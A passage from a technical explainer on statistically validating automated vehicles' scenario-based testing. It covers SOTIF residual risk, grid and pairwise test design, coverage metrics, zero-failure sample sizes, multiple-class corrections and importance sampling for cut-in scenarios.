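| Full tree | 26% |

The same drives can seem to cover everything or very little, depending on how many features an engineer counts. The simulation had produced every combination of roads and signs after 12,233 segments, but 3,702 combinations in the full tree never appeared. More driving would fill the gaps slowly, because the 15 most common of the 175 observed combinations of roads, signs and moving objects accounted for about three quarters of all segments.

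A list of 3,702 missing combinations is too long to study, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. One pair was a yield sign and heavy traffic, because the only junction with a yield sign on the maps was on a small side road where traffic was unlikely to build up. An engineer can fix that by using a different map. Other missing combinations may be impossible, because the tree excludes only the impossible combinations that its designers thought of. The drives may therefore have reached more than 26% of the achievable combinations.

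### Unknown scenarios under ISO 21448

No check against a list or a recording can prove that nothing is missing. ISO 21448 acknowledges this and covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Koopman and Widen describe two causes of such hazards, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A system might brake for a shadow because nobody specified what it should do about shadows, or because its camera cannot tell a shadow from an obstacle.

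The standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and change the system. For unknown ones, they must show that the chance of encountering one is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but according to the review, it offers no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

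Engineers can still estimate the harm without listing the causes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes unnecessarily, so that the vehicle could be hit from behind. The acceptable rate comes from human driving. If all vehicles in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is M/A kilometres, and unintended braking must happen no more than once per M/A kilometres on average. Engineers then count every unintended braking event in a test fleet, whether a shadow, a bridge or something they hadn't imagined triggered it.

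This brings back the problem of distance that scenario classes were supposed to solve. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. They quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world driving as today's Level 2 systems, which a person still supervises. That distance is practical, but it is far less than the same derivation would require for Level 3.

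The standard also requires monitoring after release. When a car in service meets an unknown hazardous scenario, engineers can describe it, give it parameters and ranges, and add it to the list. Often the addition will be a new parameter for an existing class, such as the sun's angle in a cut-in. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. If they are right, cars will meet some unknown scenarios for the first time on public roads.

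### Passing by narrowing the ranges

Manufacturers know their systems' weaknesses and have an interest in choosing ranges that avoid them. The usual reply is that manufacturers who did this would also have to narrow the ODD. The regulation's ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions applies whenever the system is switched on, so a manufacturer that tests only on dry roads must declare that limit and stop the system from driving in the rain. A narrower ODD also makes a car harder to sell, because the car hands control back to its driver more often. ISO 21448 requires scenarios that represent the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and it explicitly extends the search for hazards beyond the ODD.

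This reply works for conditions that the vehicle can recognise, such as its own speed or the type of road. It works less well for friction, which is hard for a car to measure before it brakes, and it does not work for other people's behaviour. A maker cannot declare that nobody will pull out 35 km/h slower than its car. It can only change how its own car drives, for example by keeping it to at most 30 km/h faster than the next lane.

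Ranges can also narrow without anyone declaring it. De Gelder and Op den Camp made their 63 hours of recordings by day and in good weather, and they warn that using such data for a substantially different ODD needs extra justification. A maker that took its ranges from similar recordings and declared an all-weather system would have tested too little, even though every range came from real traffic. The same happens when a maker holds a parameter constant within a class without stating it. An examiner can catch many of these cases by going through the declared ODD condition by condition and asking which values the maker tested for each.

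## Grids, step sizes and coverage

After choosing the classes and their ranges, engineers must decide which values to test. A range of 10 to 40 km/h contains infinitely many speeds, so they replace it with a finite set of values or cells, a step called discretisation. The simplest method is a grid, in which they take values at regular intervals for every parameter and test every combination.

### Two grids on the cut-in class

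In the invented cut-in class, steps of 10 km/h, 10 m and 0.5 m/s give four speed differences, five distances and three sideways speeds, or 60 tests. None of them falls in the failure pocket at 33 to 37 km/h and 28 to 32 m, because the nearest grid values are 30 and 40 km/h, and 25 and 35 m. Halving the steps gives 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 tests, and five of them, all at 35 km/h and 30 m, fall in the pocket.

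The finer grid's result was also lucky. Both grids start at the ends of the ranges, but an engineer could just as well start them half a step further in.

| Steps | Grid starts at the ends of the ranges | Grid starts half a step in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h, 10 m, 0.5 m/s | 60 tests, pocket missed | 24 tests, pocket hit |
| 5 km/h, 5 m, 0.25 m/s | 315 tests, pocket hit | 192 tests, pocket missed |

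On the shifted fine grid, the speeds on either side of the pocket are 32.5 and 37.5 km/h, so its 192 tests miss a failure that the coarse grid finds with 24. If a pocket of this size is placed at random away from the edges, the coarse grid has a 16% chance (4/10 × 4/10) of hitting it and the fine grid has a 64% chance. A hit is certain only if the steps are no larger than the pocket, here 4 km/h and 4 m. An engineer who picks a step size is therefore guessing the size of the smallest failure region that matters.

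A grid also wastes tests on parameters that make no difference. The sideways speed has no effect in the pocket, so four of the five hits add no information. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, found a similar parameter in about 400 simulations of a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed. They varied the car's starting position, the pedestrian's waiting time and the speed of another car, and the other car's speed had a negligible influence on the outcome. A grid with ten values per parameter would have needed 1,000 tests to cover what are in effect 100 situations. But engineers often have to run the tests to learn which parameters matter.

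### Growth with the number of parameters

Real classes usually have more than three parameters. Adding the ego vehicle's speed, the sideways distance and road friction to the invented class would bring its total to six, and testing ten values of each would take 10⁶, or a million, tests. If each simulation takes a minute, a hundred computers running in parallel would need about a week.

Halving the steps turns ten values per parameter into nineteen and raises the number of tests to 19⁶, about 47 million. The same hundred computers would need almost eleven months to run them and would have to start again after a significant software update. With n parameters, halving every step multiplies the number of tests by roughly 2ⁿ, so a grid that works well for two or three parameters is impractical for ten. On a test track, where a run takes minutes and needs a crew, even the 315 tests of the invented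 class would be a large programme.

### What a grid can prove about the points between

A grid, like any set of tests, rules out failure between its points if every tested margin is greater than K·r. Here K is the most the margin can change per unit of distance, and r is the greatest distance from an untested point to the nearest tested one.

Take a system that waits 0.5 seconds after the other car's first sideways movement and then brakes at 6 m/s². With a closing speed of v metres per second and a starting distance of d metres, the smallest gap during the run is

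m = d − 0.5v − v²/12

Speeds and distances have different units, so it is easier to give each parameter its own rate of change than to invent a common scale. Each extra metre of starting distance adds 1 m to the margin. Each extra km/h of closing speed removes at most 0.65 m, and that much only near 40 km/h. Sideways speed has no effect, because the system reacts to the first movement.

On the coarse grid, no untested point is more than 5 km/h and 5 m away from a tested one. Between tests, the margin can therefore fall by at most

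5 × 0.653 + 5 × 1 = 8.27 m

At starting distances of 25 to 45 m, the smallest tested margin is 9.16 m, at 40 km/h and 25 m. Since this is more than 8.27 m, tests at four speeds and three distances rule out a collision throughout this part of the class. The guarantee is conservative because it allows for a gap as small as 0.9 m, although the real gap never falls below 9.16 m.

With steps reduced to 5 km/h and 5 m, the margin can fall by at most 4.13 m between tests. That extends the guarantee down to starting distances of 20 m, where the smallest margin is 4.16 m. Extending it much further would take an impractical number of tests. At 16 m and 40 km/h, the system avoids the other car by only 16 cm, so the steps around that point would have to be smaller than 0.19 km/h and 0.19 m. Engineers can save tests by using small steps only where the margins are small, but no grid is fine enough close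 to the edge of a failure region.

### Why the bound is hard to justify

K in this example came from a formula for the system's braking. Nobody has such a formula for a real system, and a wrong K invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the system brakes as described except in the failure pocket, where it loses track of the other car and doesn't brake at all. The four nearest tests, at 30 and 40 km/h and at 25 and 35 m, still have margins of 9 to 25 m. An engineer who relied on the braking formula would wrongly declare this part of the class free of collisions. Estimating K from the differences between neighbouring tests would not help, because the pocket affects none of those tests.

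Software that switches between manoeuvres causes similar jumps even when it works as designed. A version of the system might set its braking once, when the sideways movement starts, at 6 m/s² if the time to collision is 3 seconds or less and at a more comfortable 3 m/s² otherwise. At a starting distance of 25 m, the switch comes at a closing speed of 30 km/h. At that speed the system brakes hard and keeps a gap of 15.0 m, but at 29.9 km/h it brakes gently and keeps only 9.3 m. The 0.1 km/h difference changes the margin by 5.7 m, and an even smaller difference across the threshold would change it by slightly more, so no finite K exists.

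Developers who know where the switches are can divide the class along them and test each part with its own grid and its own K. The line is easy to draw in this example because the time to collision is 3 seconds wherever d = 3v. But a real planner may choose among braking, swerving and waiting several times a second, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. An outside examiner would usually not know where the lines are.

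Learned perception makes K even harder to establish. Downing and Bultan note that neural networks are sensitive to small changes in their input. Moving the other car by 1 m is a small step in the parameter space, but it changes thousands of pixels in the camera image. A network's output usually varies continuously with the pixels, so a finite K may exist for the network alone, but it can be so large that no practical grid meets the condition. The driving software often compares the output with a threshold to decide whether an object is there, which adds a jump at the threshold.

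In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić attribute this instability to how people train networks. Their theorems indicate that networks that are both accurate and stable exist, but that modern algorithms do not compute them. This result is general and gives no value of K for any particular car, but it makes it risky to assume that a network is stable because it has been accurate in tests.

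Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, formalised and evaluated the discretisation step for driving functions that contain such networks. According to Schütt and colleagues, the study showed that testing on a grid misses scenarios more critical than the ones simulated. Weissensteiner and Stettinger read the study as showing that certain ways of discretising cannot support a safety argument, but they add that its experiments dealt only with perception. This limits what the results imply for a whole vehicle, because a car that misses an obstacle in one camera image may detect it in the next and still stop in time. But the results do undermine the assumption behind the bound for perception, where that assumption was already weakest.

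### Combination testing

If a full grid has too many tests to run, engineers can use combination testing, which requires only that every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. In the pairwise version (t = 2), every speed must occur with every distance and every sideways speed, and every distance must occur with every sideways speed. Each test covers several of these pairs.

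On the coarse grid of the invented class, 20 tests instead of 60 are enough to cover every pair of parameter values. Each of the 20 pairs of speed and distance needs only one sideways speed, and an engineer can rotate through the three sideways speeds so that all the other pairs occur too. On the fine grid, 63 tests replace 315. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. For six parameters with ten values each, the full grid has 1,000,000 tests, while covering every pair takes at least 100.

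| Requirement | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Every value occurs once | 10 |
| Every pair occurs (t = 2) | 100 |
| Every triple occurs (t = 3) | 1,000 |
| Full grid (t = 6) | 1,000,000 |

Practical algorithms may need more tests than these minimums, but still far fewer than the full grid. The method is based on the idea that many faults depend on only a few conditions. A fault that appears whenever two particular values coincide will appear in a pairwise set unless another parameter hides it.

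The failure pocket is such a fault, since it depends on speed and distance but not on sideways speed. The 63 pairwise tests on the fine grid include one at 35 km/h and 30 m, which ends in a crash. The 20 tests on the coarse grid miss the pocket, as do the full 60, because the guarantee covers only the values chosen for the grid.

Suppose the system crashes in the pocket only when the other car moves sideways faster than 1.2 m/s, so the failure depends on three parameters. The pairwise set still has only one test at 35 km/h and 30 m. That test uses one of five sideways speeds, and only two of them (1.25 and 1.5 m/s) cause a crash. If the speed was chosen arbitrarily, the test has a 60% chance of missing the failure. Three-way testing would find it, but with three parameters that means running the full grid.

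In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues argue that combination testing is the only common approach that could make a set of tests represent the ODD, as ISO 21448 requires, because it works through the interactions systematically. But they object to fixing one value in advance for each part of a range, because no single value can represent its part of the range in every scenario. For example, a speed that is typical on a straight road may not be typical in a sharp bend.

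Two researchers tested an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the vehicle ahead. They modelled the scenarios with 31 parameters and divided each parameter's range into three parts. A full grid would have about 618 trillion combinations. Covering every part at least once took 7 tests, and covering every pair of parts from different parameters took 80.

Birkemeyer and colleagues measured how well the tests worked by injecting random faults into 50 versions of the cruise control and counting how many of these versions each set of tests exposed. They compared three ways of choosing values: a fixed value that experts had assigned to each part, a random value within each part, and a random value from the whole range. They repeated the random choices ten times.

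In the pairwise comparison, 80 tests with random values within each part exposed significantly more faulty versions than 80 tests with fixed values. Drawing values from the whole range meant that the parts no longer had to be combined, which reduced the pairwise set to 30 tests. These did about as well as the 80 tests with fixed values. In the smaller sets, which covered each value or part only once, 5 tests with values drawn from the whole range did better than 7 with fixed values.

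These results come from one fairly simple function, and random injected faults may not resemble real developers' mistakes. Still, the fixed and random sets of 80 covered exactly the same pairs, so the difference came from where the tests lay within each part, which a count of covered pairs does not measure. Birkemeyer and colleagues also tried replacing tests in which nothing entered the sensor's view during the first ten seconds, redrawing values up to 50 times. This helped the smallest sets but made little difference to the pairwise sets.

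### Coverage depends on the size of the cells

Since a continuous parameter space has infinitely many points, no finite set of tests covers any measurable share of it. To get a percentage, engineers divide the space into cells and count a cell as covered if it contains at least one test:

coverage = cells with at least one test / all cells

The percentage depends on how the cells are drawn. In the table below, each cell contains the points in the class that are closer to one grid point than to any other. The tests are the 60 tests and the 315 tests from the two grids that start at the ends of the ranges.

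| Grid that defines the cells | Cells | Coverage by the 60 tests | Coverage by the 315 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h, 10 m, 0.5 m/s | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 km/h, 5 m, 0.25 m/s | 315 | 19% | 100% |
| 2.5 km/h, 2.5 m, 0.125 m/s | 1,989 | 3% | 16% |

The same 60 tests can cover everything or almost nothing, depending on the cell size. If the whole class is a single cell, one test gives 100% coverage, and as the cells shrink, the coverage of any finite set of tests falls towards zero. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the cell size. Even with it, 100% coverage only means that every cell contains at least one test, and the 60 tests reach every coarse cell but still miss the pocket.

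Coarse steps can make a result much less precise. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) presents a method that estimates how many of a neural network's possible inputs lead to unsafe outputs, and applies it to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With input values in steps of 0.1, the method produced an interval 64.8% wide, too wide to give more than a rough idea of how many inputs are unsafe. Steps of 0.001 reduced the width to 2.83%. The calculation time rose only from 213 to 242 minutes, whereas on a grid, steps a hundred times smaller would multiply the number of tests by about a hundred for every parameter.

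The shape of a failure region matters as well as its size. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, the critical cases lay near a diagonal line through the parameter space, which separated runs where the car passed before the pedestrian from runs where it passed after. A grid of square cells can have tests on both sides of such a line and none near it. Schütt and colleagues also found that the distance between scenarios in the parameter space was a poor guide to whether they would turn out alike, so they grouped the finished runs by the vehicle's path and by how critical each run became. This grouping shows more clearly which tests were redundant, but only after someone has run them, and the groups may change with the next software version.

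### Setting limits for coverage and for coarseness

Counting cells gives a situation that occurs every day the same weight as one that occurs once in a decade. Weissensteiner and Stettinger instead weight each section of a range by how often its values occur in traffic. If 5% of cut-ins have a speed difference of 30 to 40 km/h and 30% have a distance of 25 to 35 m, and the two are independent, a test representing both sections contributes 1.5% to the coverage of the class. An authority could then require a minimum coverage. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73%, the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of its mean.

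This weighting does not solve the problem of cell size. Weissensteiner and Stettinger imagine one manufacturer that claims complete coverage after testing coarsely, and another that claims slightly less after testing much more finely. The first reports higher coverage even though its evidence is weaker. They therefore add a second criterion, which limits how much the real values in a section may differ from the single value that represents them. They measure this difference by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For sections of equal width with evenly distributed values, the variance is the squared width divided by 12, so halving the width from 10 km/h to 5 km/h cuts the variance to a quarter, from 8.3 to 2.1.

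To choose the test values, they use k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with a few representative values, assigns every recorded value to the nearest one, moves each representative to the mean of its group, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The total variance of a parameter splits into two parts:

V_total = W + B

W is the average variance within the groups, and B is the variance between their representatives. Since the total variance is fixed, tighter groups mean test values that are further apart. A further step adjusts the groups so that common values get a tighter limit than rare ones.

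The limit on variance determines how many tests a class needs. If a class has four parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, and nothing is known about how often their values occur, a total variance limit of 0.02 allows 0.005 for each parameter. Cutting a range into j equal sections gives each section a variance of 1/(12j²), so each range needs five sections and the class needs 5⁴ = 625 tests. Lowering the total limit to 0.005 requires nine sections per range and 6,561 tests.

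Traffic data reduce the number of tests needed because real values cluster. Weissensteiner and Stettinger built two classes for one intersection from the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic, using another road user's speed, heading, sideways position and starting delay as parameters. With the data, they needed 83.23% fewer tests in one class and 75.89% fewer in the other to reach the same weighted variance. The larger reduction came mostly from a correlation between heading and sideways position. These percentages are based on how closely the tests match the traffic, so they do not show whether the smaller set would find the same failures.

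Weissensteiner and Stettinger also combine the two criteria in one formula, as an illustration. If r is the total variance, which they call the residual risk, the required coverage is

1 − 1/(250r + 10)

The formula requires 93.3% coverage for r = 0.02 and never less than 90%. It is meant to require more coverage when testing is coarser, up to complete coverage, but the requirement always stays below 100%. One passed test that stands for an entire class would therefore satisfy it. With four evenly distributed parameters, for example, r is 0.33 and the required coverage is 98.9%, while the single test covers 100%. An authority would still have to enforce a separate limit on the variance.

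The name "residual risk" also overstates what r measures, because r depends only on how coarse the tests are and not on how the system behaves between them. Weissensteiner and Stettinger themselves call variance a weak measure of risk. For example, the failure pocket accounts for 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, and a coverage requirement of 99.73% lets a manufacturer leave out 27 in 10,000, which could include the whole pocket. Even if the manufacturer leaves nothing out, the tests could miss the pocket because it lies among rare values, where the method allows the widest sections.

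The two criteria do make results comparable. The test values do not depend on the system under test, so an authority could give every manufacturer the same tests, run them in parallel, and split them between simulators and test tracks. It could also see at once if a manufacturer had reached a high coverage figure by using very wide sections.

### When more coverage does not mean better knowledge

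Independent test organisations also want a fixed set of tests. In *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario Parameters* (2025), Min and colleagues propose such a set and compare it with three alternatives. Each test covers a neighbourhood of grid points instead of one cell. The neighbourhood is small if the scenario is common and dangerous, and large if it is rare or harmless, so the tests are closer together where accidents are likely.

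Simulations of a human driver provide an estimate of the danger. A neural network trained on German motorway recordings controls the simulated driver's acceleration and braking, and a separate model controls lane changes. An algorithm then adds tests one at a time, starting near the estimated boundary between collision and no collision, until every grid point belongs to some test's neighbourhood. Another algorithm removes tests that have become redundant.

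For a class in which the vehicle ahead brakes, the method reduced 1,491 grid points to 141 tests. The class in which another car cuts in had three parameters: relative speed, distance, and the time the other car took to settle in the lane. Steps of 2 m/s, 2 m and 0.2 seconds gave 11,776 grid points, and the method selected 482 of them, about 4%.

In the cut-in class, Min and colleagues gave every method 482 tests. The Monte Carlo method picks points at random, and importance sampling picks more points where danger and frequency are high. Min and colleagues also tested all the grid points in simulation to find the system's actual boundary between collision and no collision. With all parameters scaled to the same range, they measured how far the boundary estimated from each set of tests deviated from the actual one.

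| Method | Coverage | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 100% | 8% |
| Combination testing | 86.5% | 14% |
| Monte Carlo | 84.3% | 19% |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |

The coverage column is a poor basis for comparison. The new method reaches 100% by construction, because it keeps adding tests until nothing is uncovered, and all four methods are scored on the neighbourhoods it defines. The boundary error is a fairer measure because it compares each estimate with the results of exhaustive testing. By that measure, importance sampling located the edge of the failure region slightly more accurately than the new method, although it had the lowest coverage of the four and left more than a quarter of the class uncovered.

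Coverage still matters, because importance sampling concentrates on places where someone already expects danger, and a failure elsewhere could lie in the 28% it left uncovered. But the new method's neighbourhoods rest on a similar expectation, since one test can represent the points around it only if the system behaves similarly at all of them. Min and colleagues state this assumption. They also base their measure of danger on a model of a human driver, who would handle the invented pocket without difficulty. Because cut-ins in the pocket are also rare, the method would use some of its largest neighbourhoods around it. One passed test nearby could then mark the whole pocket as covered.

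## Random sampling and the confidence it gives

An engineer who draws test points at random needs no assumption about how the system behaves between them. The engineer can then conclude, with a given confidence, that the system fails in less than a given share of cases, though a small failure region may still exist.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails a randomly drawn test with probability e. It passes one test with probability 1 − e, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To claim that the true failure probability is below e, an engineer needs a run of passes so long that a system failing that often would rarely produce it. If the engineer accepts a chance d of being wrong, the run is long enough once

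(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ d

or, solved for the number of tests,

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e)

To show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%, a system has to pass 299 tests without a failure. For 0.1%, it has to pass 2,995. Dividing 3 by that probability gives nearly the same answers. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death is based on the same reasoning, with miles in place of tests.

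The 95% confidence describes the risk of wrongly accepting a system, though it is easy to misread as the chance that the system is good enough. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests about one time in twenty, so an authority that tested many such systems would accept about 5% of them.

A test plan can allow for failures if it includes more tests. To support the same 1% claim, the engineer needs 473 tests if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. The engineer has to choose the plan before the first test. Someone who aims for 299 passes, sees one failure and then extends the series to 473 tests has given the system two chances to pass. If the system fails 1% of the time, this raises the risk of wrongly accepting it from 5% to 7.6%.

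The rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests.

The number of random tests needed does not depend on the number of parameters. A grid of six parameters with ten values each requires a million tests, but 299 random tests support the 1% claim whether the class has three parameters or sixty. If the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same parameter values, the claim applies to its average failure probability, as long as each test uses newly drawn values.

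### Random tests and the failure pocket

The invented system's failure pocket fills 1/75 of the invented cut-in class, so sixty tests drawn evenly from the class find it with probability

1 − (74/75)⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

and 224 tests find it 95% of the time. The grid of 60 tests had only a 16% chance of hitting a randomly placed pocket of this size. It does worse because it repeats the same 20 combinations of speed and distance at three sideways speeds, whereas each random test has a new speed and a new distance.

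All of this holds for a uniform sample, in which every combination in the class is equally likely. A traffic-weighted sample draws each combination as often as it occurs on the road. Only 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins from the class falls in the pocket, so a traffic-weighted sample gives very different results for the same system.

| | Uniform sample | Traffic-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test hits the pocket | 1 in 75 | 1 in 10,000 |
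| Chance that 60 tests find it | 55% | 0.6% |
| Tests needed to find it 95% of the time | 224 | 29,956 |
| What a long run of passes supports | Failures fill little of the class | Failures are rare on the road |

A low failure rate across the parameter space does not imply a low failure rate in real traffic, or vice versa. If a system passes 299 cut-in tests drawn uniformly from the parameter space, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of that space. But if real cut-ins are 20 times as dense in one part of the space as an even spread would make them, and the failures lie in that part, they could affect almost 20% of real cut-ins.

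The uniform figure also depends on where the ranges end. If the engineer raises the upper limit of the distance range from 45 to 85 m and the system handles all the added cut-ins, the pocket's share of the class halves. The system's chance of passing 299 uniformly sampled tests then rises from 1.8% to 13.5%, although neither the software nor the traffic has changed. A manufacturer could therefore improve a system's chance of passing by adding easy cases to the class.

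An engineer can answer the question a regulator usually asks with a traffic-weighted sample, but this requires a good exposure distribution and a great many tests. Supporting a claim that a system meets the invented risk limit of 2 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins takes 14,978 passes in a row. A hundred computers can run that many tests in a few hours, but it is not feasible on a test track. The invented system crashes in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins and so meets the limit, yet it would pass them all only 22% of the time. To accept such a system more reliably, the engineer would have to plan a longer series that allows some failures.

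### Confidence levels that rest on an assumption

A published confidence level can come from an assumption about similar cases instead of from random sampling. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a driving test in which an automated vehicle has to avoid a collision in every selected case of a class. They derive the confidence level from the assumption that a system which passes one case will very probably pass the cases around it, and they make this neighbourhood smaller for harder cases. For cut-ins, they set the probability of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero, which would be wrong for any case next to the invented pocket.

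Liu, Wang and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They derived the cut-in class from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded the combinations by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. They then chose 36 cases for a confidence level of 95%, with more of them where the risk was high. Autoware was run three times on each case and avoided a collision in all 36. If the cases had been independent random draws, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 8%. The repeated runs add little, because they cover the same 36 points.

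The system passed 6 of the 14 classes in the test. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software on a track, using five cases from each of two other classes, and it passed all ten. Passing five randomly chosen cases in a class would rule out only failure probabilities above 45%. The team presents the track runs as a demonstration that the method works with real cars, and ten tests can't support a stronger claim.

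### Repairs use up the evidence

A run of passed tests, like road miles, is evidence only about the software version that produced it, unless the engineer can show that a later change could not affect the results for that class of scenarios.

Tests that guided a repair are even less reliable evidence of how often the repaired system will fail. In 299 uniform tests, the invented system would crash about four times. Suppose the developers study those four crashes and write a repair that covers the four points but only half of the pocket. The system would then pass the same 299 tests, however large the unrepaired half was. A new random set of 299 tests would hit that half 86% of the time. Developers can keep the old tests to check that an old fault has not returned, but they need new random tests to support a claim about failure probability.

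Drawing new tests solves the problem only once. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, none of the attempted repairs works, and the developers draw 299 new tests after each one. Each set has a 5% chance of producing no failures, so over ten attempts the chance of at least one such set is about 40%. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% risk of wrong acceptance among the attempts, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 passes without a failure, and the total risk stays below 5% however often the developers try. An authority can apply this remedy only if it knows about every attempt, including those that failed.

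### A hundred classes at once

A system has to cope with many classes of scenarios, and the chance of wrongly passing it on at least one grows with the number of classes. If an authority runs 299 tests in each of 100 classes, and the system fails 1% of the time in every class, it will still pass about five classes by luck, on average. The chance that it passes at least one is over 99%.

To be 95% confident in all 100 claims together, the authority can divide the permitted 5% by 100 and test each class with d = 0.0005:

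n ≥ ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 756.3

Each class then needs 757 passes instead of 299. This correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, works even if the results in different classes depend on one another, as they will when the same faulty camera affects several. A thousand classes would need 986 passes each, because the number of tests per class grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

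The total for 100 classes is 75,700 tests. Treating all traffic as one class would take only 299 tests, with situations drawn according to how often they occur. But like total mileage, that sample supports a claim only about the overall failure probability, so it could miss a type of situation in which the system always fails.

### Importance sampling

Most of the tests in a traffic-weighted sample are harmless. Importance sampling draws the dangerous combinations more often than they occur and then corrects the result. Let p be the exposure distribution and q the distribution from which the tests actually come. A test at point v gets the weight

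w(v) = p(v) / q(v)

and the estimated probability of failure is

P(F) ≈ (1/n) × [w(v₁)·I(v₁) + … + w(vₙ)·I(vₙ)]

where I(v) is 1 if the system fails at v and 0 if it passes. A combination that the engineer tests 50 times as often as it occurs counts one fiftieth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose that 1% of real cut-ins combine a large speed difference with a medium distance, and that the invented pocket lies inside this region. The engineer takes half of 10,000 tests from the region and half from the rest of the class, and keeps the proportions of real traffic within each half. A crash inside the region has the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The pocket, which real traffic hits once in 10,000 cut-ins, now comes up once in 200 tests. About 50 tests end in a crash, and the estimate is

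50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001

which is the true value. With ordinary traffic-weighted sampling, the engineer would see one crash on average and none at all 37% of the time.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) gives the formulas for how many tests each method needs. Ordinary sampling takes about 411,000 tests to estimate the pocket's probability to within 20% at 80% confidence, while this version of importance sampling takes about 8,200.

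If q contained only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic, every weight would equal P(F) and a single test would give the exact answer. But the engineer would have to know P(F) to build that distribution. Zhao and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to approximate it. They simulate a batch of tests, shift the sampling distribution towards the weighted failures, and repeat.

### How a poor sampling distribution hides failures

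The example worked because the engineer guessed the right region. Now suppose the pocket lies in the other 99% of traffic and the true probability of failure is still 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens in 10,000 tests as the engineer moves more of them into the wrong region.

| Share of tests in the wrong region | Chance of seeing any crash | Estimate after one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in traffic | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
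| 50% | 40% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 990 in 10,000 |

The method in the bottom row is still correct on average. About one series in a thousand will give an estimate of the failure probability that is roughly a thousand times too high, and the rest will give zero. An engineer runs only one series, so they will almost certainly get zero. If q is zero over part of a failure region, even the average is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore require that q be zero at a failure only where p is also zero.

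Observing many failures does not show that the estimate is sound. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies this problem in language models, where the rare event may be a harmful answer. It explains that an estimate can collapse even when the sampling has made such events more frequent, because it neglects other ways for them to happen. In a class of cut-in scenarios, a sample could contain hundreds of rear-end collisions and give a narrow error range, yet miss a side collision that matters more.

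A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary traffic. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected crash cannot distort the result much. A related problem is that the distributions engineers usually fit have light tails, meaning they give almost no probability to extreme values. This makes estimates of very small probabilities unstable. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, and on their test problems the estimates became more accurate and converged faster.

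The usual error range is an approximation that is reliable only with many tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead uses inequalities that hold for any finite number of weighted tests. These inequalities cannot correct for a sampling distribution that rarely or never produces a particular failure.

When no test fails, importance sampling can give a looser limit on the failure probability of the whole class than ordinary sampling does. Ten thousand passes on ordinary traffic-weighted tests support a failure probability below 3 in 10,000. If half the tests come from the suspected region instead, a failure elsewhere would have a weight of 1.98, so ten thousand passes support a limit of only about 6 in 10,000 for the class. The extra tests in the suspected region tighten the limit there, but they leave fewer tests for the rest of the class,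 where the limit becomes looser.

### Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to cut-ins in 2016. Cars in a study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes, and in about 173,600 of them the following car was closing in on the car ahead. The researchers used these to build a model of how fast the car cutting in goes, how much room it leaves and how soon a collision would follow. They then tested a simulated vehicle that had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

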